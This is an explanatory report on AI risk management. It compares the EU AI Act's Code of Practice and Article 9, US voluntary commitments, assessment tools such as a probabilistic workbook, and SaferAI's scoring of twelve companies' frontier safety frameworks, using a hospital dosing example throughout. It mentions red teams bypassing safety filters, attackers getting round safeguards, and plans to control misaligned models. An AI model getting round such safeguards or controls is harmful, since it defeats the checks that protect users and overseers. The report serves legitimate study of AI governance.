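### Acceptance with a safety margin

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories divide it into tiers. The Code requires these tiers to be measurable and based on what a model can do, with at least one above the model's present level. Signatories may also include estimates of risk in the definition. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a similar compromise in 2024, but they wanted companies to derive the capability level from a risk threshold. The Code requires signatories to justify their tiers, but not to derive them from a stated amount of harm.

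A signatory to the Code must estimate the risk and may then judge it by the model's capabilities. It must take the estimate into account, but no rule links a particular estimate to a particular decision. It must also justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Because the Code does not define "acceptable", the signatory is in effect defending its own definition to the AI Office.

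The safety margin is the most useful addition. It must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 52%. In the past, users with better tools have got about ten points more out of the company's models than its own testers did. With a ten-point margin, the company must act at 50%, so the new model needs the stronger safeguards. With a five-point margin, the threshold would be 55% and the model would not need them. The Code sets no size for the margin, but it mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration, which would favour ten points here.

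If the risk is unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that it soon will be, the signatory may not proceed. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat risk identification, analysis and acceptance. The Model Report must explain how the signatory reached its decision and when its justification would no longer hold.

The Code relaxes its security requirements, though, if an openly downloadable model is more capable than the one being protected. This is marginal-risk reasoning, since stealing a model adds little risk if thieves can download a better one. As more capable open models are released, the exemption will cover more capable models too, whatever their total risk.

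The Code requires a signatory to complete the full process before releasing a model. Campos and colleagues wanted developers to do most of it before the final training run. During development, the Code requires only lighter tests, at trigger points that the signatory picks and justifies. After release, the signatory monitors the model and gives independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. The signatory normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

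Someone inside the company has to be responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's commitment on this, which divides responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the hospital, the board might oversee the risk, the head of the software team own it, a safety officer monitor it, and an internal auditor check the work of the other three. This would help with the unclear rota, because a named person would have to fix it.

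### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its work matched the Code. A different code, on the Act's transparency requirements, has more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

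Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Meta, which did not sign, must show by other means that it has assessed and reduced systemic risks. The Code also states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

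Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, the lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

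The AI Office has few people to read the companies' answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. They had 5 to 15 providers in mind, and 36 people might manage to examine each of those in some depth, but if there were hundreds of models, the staff would mostly have to rely on what the companies wrote.

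Martino Lena argues that access alone will not be enough, because companies still choose what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Code already obliges signatories to justify their acceptance decisions to the AI Office, so her complaint is a little too strong in their case. But her proposal would let outsiders compare companies, and a regulator with no official limit to apply could at least see which company's choices were unusually lax.

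### Article 9 and its delayed standard

The Code covers models, but a product built on a model, such as the hospital's assistant, may fall under Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires a risk management system for AI that the Act classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or serves as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

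The provider, here the company that sells the assistant, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and revise the assessment using data collected after the sale. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the unclear rota would probably fall outside it.

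The European Commission's *Article 9* also requires the provider to reduce risk until what remains, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgement or what level of risk is acceptable, but it does set the order of measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", then add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. This order resembles Guide 51's ranking and would favour copying the medicines list from the pharmacy system over a warning banner. British nuclear operators can refuse a safety measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate, but this part of Article 9 does not mention cost, so it is stricter if read literally.

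These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but days before that date the EU published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, that postponed them. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as education and employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where sector law has similar ones. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives medical devices as an example of such a sector.

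The classification of an assistant sold in the EU would probably depend on whether it counts as a medical device. Software that recommends doses likely does, but software that only drafts letters may not. If it doesn't, Article 9 may never apply, even though a wrong dose in a letter can injure a patient.

A European standard is supposed to explain how to comply. The European standards body CEN submitted a draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, to its members in May 2026. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The draft is not meant for managing risks that organisations themselves face, which makes it closer to Guide 51 than to ISO 31000.

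Germany's public consultation on the draft ran until November 11, 2026, according to DIN. To save time, the European bodies decided in 2025 to skip the formal vote on such standards if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then leave the comments they receive for the next version. Providers may therefore have to work for a time with a text that has faults commenters have already pointed out.

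The companion standard on quality management is further along. Voting on it closed in June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but it was not yet a harmonised standard. Providers who follow a harmonised standard can presume that they comply with the law.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making voluntary commitments directly to him (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

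The White House announced deadlines on December 3, as Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so missing a date would break a public promise but would not by itself break the law.

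The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for the standards. Until the standards exist, an auditor may have little to check beyond whether a company follows its own rules. Once they exist, auditors could compare the company's risk estimates with its stated risk tolerance, provided the standards require one. A company could pass while accepting a great deal of risk if the standards deal only with matters such as sign-offs and record-keeping.

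### Where the texts diverge

| Stage | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | EU Code | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose, context and people affected | The organisation's AI work and objectives | One advanced model over its whole life | One high-risk system and its purpose |
| Identification | Any impact, with 12 generative AI risks as prompts | Risks to objectives, with a list of AI risk sources | Four specified risks and an open search | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights |
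| Analysis | Likelihood and impact, by any method | Consequences and likelihood, by a repeatable process | Tests, scenarios, a risk model and an estimate | Estimates for intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| Evaluation | The organisation's own tolerance | The organisation's own criteria | The company's own capability tiers, with a margin | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" |
| Treatment | Responses in order of priority | Controls, with reasons for any left out | Withhold, restrict or add safeguards, then reassess | Design first, then controls, then information |
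| Who checks | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it | A certification auditor, for 42001 only | The AI Office | A conformity assessment before sale |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The texts agree most about the order of the steps and least about what should happen when a risk is too high. A company using NIST's framework decides for itself whether to go ahead. A signatory of the Code has promised not to proceed, and the AI Office can ask for its reasons if it does. The texts also differ at the decisive stage, where an assessor following Article 9 must judge the risk that remains after controls, while one following the Code can rely largely on what the model can do.

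The hospital could fall into a gap between the Code and Article 9. Its vendor may follow the Code and report to the AI Office on weapons and cyberattacks, but it has no reason to assess a new model's switch from "2×" to "twice daily", because that change poses no systemic risk. If the assistant is not a high-risk system, the company that sells it has no duty under Article 9 to assess the change either. The hospital would have to test each new version itself, and its contract would have to require the vendor to announce every change of model early enough for that testing.

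## What assessment tools and company safety frameworks carry over

The official texts set out the steps an assessor must take but mostly do not specify the method. Researchers have partly filled this gap with tools ranging from a simple grid to a large workbook, and twelve AI companies have published their own safety frameworks. These tools and frameworks borrow much from risk management theory, but there is very little evidence on how well the borrowed parts work together.

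### A workbook for probabilistic assessment

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, describe the most ambitious of these tools, a spreadsheet workbook that adapts methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering to general-purpose AI. The version they describe is an alpha release in its first user tests. They chose to cover many risks in limited depth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

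The workbook is too coarse to assess risk at a single hospital. Its lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million of damage, so one injury every ten years would fall below that level. Suppose instead that the company selling the discharge assistant assesses it across 1,000 hospitals.

The assessors first record which version they are assessing, how much access they have to it, what they assume about its use, and what period their estimates cover. They also choose one of 11 protocols, which range from a quick pass over broad groups of features to a detailed study of how the features interact. This is the scoping stage of ISO 31000, and it already requires judgement. For example, a faulty update next month may be the largest risk the assessors find if they include the whole product line, but it is out of scope if they assess only today's model.

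### From aspects to hazards

The next step is aspect-oriented hazard analysis, which looks for hazards by starting from the system's characteristics, or "aspects". The workbook sorts aspects into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as summarising a record. Domain knowledge is the information it has about a subject, such as how medicines interact. Affordances are the connections and settings that let it act, such as permission to send letters. Impact domains are what the harm affects, such as patients' health. The workbook divides each category into groups, then individual aspects, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards. The hazards it lists are only examples, and assessors have to add their own.

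For each aspect, the assessors do a bottleneck analysis. They hold everything else fixed, imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For instance, if the assistant gains permission to send prescriptions straight to a pharmacy, its error rate stays the same but nobody reads the dose before it takes effect. The HAZOP guideword "more" prompts a similar question.

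The assessors also distinguish harms caused by the model's incompetence, such as an invented dose, from harms caused by its competence, such as accurately finding an old psychiatric diagnosis and including it in a letter that relatives will read. The two can combine, since a well-written letter may make a wrong dose harder to notice. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and they point out that standard measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence.

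Some protocols add a search for pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together. This takes time, because 20 aspects form 190 pairs. Even without the pairs, nobody can follow up every hazard, so the assessors begin with those that look most severe. This is sensible, but it means whether a hazard gets a proper severity estimate depends on a first impression of its severity.

### From hazards to a risk level

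The assessors then describe a pathway from the aspect to the harm, working forwards as in an event tree or backwards as in a fault tree. For the assistant, the pathway might begin with its ability to read doses. An update makes it misread one abbreviation, clinicians sign the letters, and patients take too much of a drug. The workbook also lists "propagation operators", which are ways that harm spreads or grows between steps. "Correlation" applies here because the same update reaches all 1,000 hospitals. "Accrual", in which small harms add up, would apply to a slight error that nobody corrects.

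Each outcome gets a severity level and a likelihood level, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of that table looks like this:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Risk level if the chance is over 1 in 10 | Risk level at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Risk level at 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
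| 3. Severe | 700 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The death counts come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding. The first boundary is 21, the next is 21 × 34 = 714, and the next is 714 × 55 = 39,270. The bands widen as they rise, from a factor of about 20 to more than 140. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this convention to reflect how AI harms could cascade through society, and did not derive it from data on past disasters.

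The assessors find the likelihood by estimating the probability of each step given the steps before it, then multiplying the estimates. In an invented example, one assessor estimates a 1 in 10 chance this year that an update misreads doses, a 1 in 5 chance that nobody notices for a week, and a 1 in 10 chance that a week of wrong doses kills at least 20 people. The product is 1 in 500, which gives a risk level of 4. A second assessor might put the same steps at 1 in 4, 2 in 5 and 1 in 5. The two assessors differ by no more than a factor of 2.5 on any step, but the second product is 1 in 50, ten times as high, which gives a risk level of 5.

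When team members disagree significantly, they compare their reasons, as in the Delphi method, and record the highest estimate they can still justify. They also log the evidence, the assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. For example, they would log a red team getting past a safety filter in 30% of attempts as partial evidence for one step. The log is the part of the workbook closest to Aven's proposal that assessors report the strength of their knowledge along with the probability.

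### What the report card shows

Finally, the spreadsheet produces a report card. For each group of aspects, it gives the highest risk level among the scenarios, with separate columns for different types of analysis. It also shows the highest level overall and relates the scenarios to six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A second output counts the scenarios in each cell of the matrix, and a third keeps the log.

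| Part of the workbook | Theory behind it | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|
| System information | Scope and context in ISO 31000 | Which versions and uses to include |
| Aspects and hazards | Taxonomies and guidewords | Which hazards to pursue, and when to stop |
| Pathways | Event trees and fault trees | Which steps matter, and how they depend on one another |
| Severity and likelihood levels | Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, in broad bands | Every estimate that no measurement supports |
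| Log | Aven's background knowledge | How strong the evidence is |
| Risk levels | Risk matrix | None by the assessor, but the designers chose the table |
| Report card | Worst case in each group | Which kinds of social damage a scenario contributes to |

Reporting the highest level prevents a long list of minor risks from diluting a serious one, but it also rewards shallow assessments. Suppose a system has only level 4 risks, and assessors have a 10% chance of overrating any one of them as a 5. With one scenario, the report card has a 10% chance of showing a 5. With 20 scenarios and independent errors, the chance is 88%. A company that searched harder would look more dangerous than a competitor with the same product, so buyers should only compare report cards from the same protocol, preferably with similar numbers of scenarios.

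The table also has the usual problems of a risk matrix. A 90% chance of 19 deaths gets level 4, while a 2% chance of 25 deaths gets level 5, even though its expected number of deaths is 34 times lower. Level 4 covers expected deaths from 0.01 to about 350. The table also has no band for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. It does avoid one fault of Cox's colouring, which is to put unlikely catastrophes in the lowest class. Even a 1 in 50 million chance of killing 500 million people gets level 6 in the table.

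The log is more useful than the number on the report card. A reader who sees only "5" cannot tell whether the assessors disagreed about the update, how quickly hospitals would notice, or how many patients would die. With the log, the company can see that its estimate depends on hospitals noticing within a week and can test that assumption.

### Questionnaires and quick grids

Most earlier tools were much simpler. For *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 16 frameworks in November 2022, mostly from governments and non-profit organisations. Three gave general advice, and the other 13 set out procedures that all used some form of questionnaire or checklist. Xia and colleagues concluded that the results relied mainly on subjective answers, which assessors' beliefs and experience could bias.

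A few of the tools, including the Canadian government's, calculated a score automatically. This makes the arithmetic consistent but does not improve the answers. If a questionnaire includes "Does a person review the output?", a hospital whose clinicians catch 90% of errors and one whose clinicians catch 50% would both answer yes and get the same score.

Xia and colleagues also found that only two of the 16 frameworks covered risks that remain after a control is applied or that the control itself creates, and both did so briefly. Many of the frameworks listed questions without accounting for how the answers depend on one another. The European Commission's trustworthy AI checklist was a partial exception, because its online version could change later questions based on earlier answers.

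*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple grid for engineering teams that want to use a language model. The team chooses one of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the model only improves what a person has written. At the second, it makes suggestions that a person must approve. At the third, it works alone under supervision, and at the highest, nobody checks its output. The team then rates the impact of an error as low, medium or high, and the grid gives one of four risk levels.

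In one of their two examples, a tool that suggests clearer wording for engineering requirements has medium impact because mistakes can affect later design work, but its risk is low because an engineer must approve each change. In the other, a tool that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them is high risk because they cannot check the answer and a wrong one could lead them to break the law.

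Otten and colleagues' grid rates uses by impact and autonomy, which they relate to severity and controllability, two of the three factors that car makers use in ISO 26262. The grid leaves out the third factor, exposure, which Otten and colleagues interpret as how often and how widely people use the model. A tool therefore gets the same rating whether it drafts one letter a month or 20,000 a year. The grid also leaves out the error rate. A hospital would presumably place its drafting assistant at the level where a person must approve the output, but if doctors sign 99 drafts in 100 without looking, the higher autonomy levels describe it better. The grid is a quick way to choose which uses need a proper assessment, but Otten and colleagues call for further research to validate it.

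*Managing the risks of generative AI*, published in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, presents a framework for companies' own risk managers. It draws on 76 articles to identify 36 risks, such as hallucinations and loss of control, and groups them into ten types. It then maps the results onto the four categories of operational risk (people, internal processes, systems and external events) in Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation.

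A wrong dose in a discharge letter could belong in all four categories if the model misread the record (systems), the clinician did not check the dose (people), the hospital had no automatic comparison (processes), and the vendor had changed the model (external events). Separating the causes helps a hospital find the manager responsible for each one, but adding up the categories could count one injury four times. Banks use these categories for their own losses, so a hospital would have to add harm to patients who never complain or sue.

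Assessors have gained better evidence since Xia and colleagues' study. They can cite a randomised trial of novices in a laboratory or the error rate in several hundred real drafts, and they can record this evidence in a tool like the workbook. SaferAI's cyber models also link test scores to estimated damage. However, deciding what a test score implies about harm outside the test still requires judgement, much as the questionnaires did.

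### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

AI companies' safety frameworks describe how they intend to find and control catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (December 2025), scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from Campos and colleagues' proposal. One criterion is whether a company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area.

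They gave each criterion a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A firm promise scored more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The overall score gives equal weight to four areas:

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
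| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
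| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row shows that an imaginary company copying the best available practice on each criterion would score three times the median of 18%. The difference is largest in governance, where good examples exist but few companies follow them. For example, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a management committee for AI risk, but nine of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion. Most companies described reasonably well how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

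The scores were lowest for analysis and evaluation. No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The hospital calculated an acceptable miss rate from its tolerance and error rate, but an outsider cannot do the same for these companies without these figures.

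The companies also scored between 0% and 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. HAZOP and open-ended red-teaming are designed to find such risks. The companies' plans for keeping control of a misaligned model mostly described research they hoped to do.

### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their frameworks, and companies do not always keep those promises. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a company would normally report them. Conversely, a company may have good internal procedures that it does not publish. The scores also do not measure whether a promise is adequate, so a company can score highly for a clear capability threshold that it has set far too high.

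The ranking depends on the weights. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Several of them also wrote the proposal that supplied the criteria. The team publishes the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores, so readers who suspect bias can check them.

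Different scorers rank the same companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Both could be right, because AI Lab Watch also considered research and model cards, but a reader cannot tell which company is safest from one ranking.

In the Future of Life Institute's later index, for summer 2026, seven experts graded nine companies. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of six areas, though the panel also criticised it for "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) also reports Anthropic's top score in a twice-yearly ranking and the finding that the industry as a whole fails to deal with "existential" threats. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety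 commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review concluded leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### Three frameworks side by side

These frameworks change often. Anthropic published a third version of its policy in February 2026, so its 34% belongs to the version of May 2025. The table below compares the three best-known frameworks as Stelling and colleagues scored them:

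| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it grades danger | Numbered safety levels, each with required safeguards | "High" and "Critical" capability | "Critical Capability Levels", mostly one per risk |
| Most specific part | How often to test models | How to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | Which security level each capability requires |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse them | Governance bodies that it does not identify |
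| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause training of more capable models | Halt development at "Critical" | No clear, binding commitment to halt |

All three frameworks use capability thresholds rather than limits on risk, and they become less precise as the danger rises. Anthropic described its safeguards for the lower level in detail but gave mostly intended outcomes for the next one, and it did not define the security needed for the level above that. OpenAI did much the same for security at "High" and "Critical". This is understandable, since nobody had built the more dangerous models, but an assessor cannot check in advance whether safeguards will be adequate when the company has not yet chosen them.

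### A biology threshold in use

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. The lower one covers help with weapons that already exist, and the higher one covers help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

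Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted, with good reason, that such tests would catch a sudden large improvement in advance. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 on some test, and three successive models score 40, 44 and 48. The company would expect the next model to score about 52 and might think it had years to prepare. If that model scored 75 instead, the company would find this out only after training it.

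A ten-point safety margin would not have given a warning here, because 48 is below 50. The test could still prevent the model's release, but the company would already have a model that thieves might steal or its own staff might use, with security designed for a weaker one. More frequent tests during training would shorten the delay. Preparing the stronger safeguards before any model needs them would help more, though the company may spend money on safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

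The judgement on Mythos 5.2 is also poor evidence that thresholds restrain companies. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need the safeguards for the higher threshold, so the case does not show what the company would have done if the model had needed them.

### Whether the tools work

No published test shows that two teams using any of these AI tools would give the same system similar ratings. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their workbook's results may not be perfectly reproducible, and their expert reviewers suggested exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Their case studies were still only planned. Otten and colleagues classified their two examples themselves. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, which does not show that another team would agree.

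Two teams using the workbook would probably agree more about a measured error rate than about which pathways to draw. The closest evidence comes from older methods. The two hospital teams that analysed the same antibiotics disagreed widely, while the Geneva reviewers, who worked from a fixed list and real letters, agreed much more. The company could easily test this prediction by giving two teams the same documents and comparing their entries before the teams talk to each other.

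No study has traced a changed release decision to a rating from one of these tools. If anything, the xAI case is evidence against such an effect. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI released the model in July 2025 and left those thresholds out of the final framework, published in August. This is one case, and a framework may discourage a risky plan so early that outsiders never hear of it. Companies could provide better evidence by recording their intended release date and safeguards before an assessment, then publishing what changed afterwards.

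None of these tools has a published record of incident forecasts to compare with what happened. Some of the workbook's ratings would be easy to check. If assessors put 200 unrelated scenarios in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 a year, between two and 20 should happen in a year. If 40 happened, the ratings were too low. Ratings of rarer events would be harder to check, because assessors who put 200 scenarios in the band from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 a year should expect at most one event in 500 years.

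For the rarer harms, assessors can only check individual steps. The company selling the assistant could run a drill with invented patients, plant a misread dose in the letters at a few hospitals, and time how long each takes to report it. If most hospitals took more than a week, the 1 in 5 in its estimate would be far too low, and the company would learn this before a real update went wrong.
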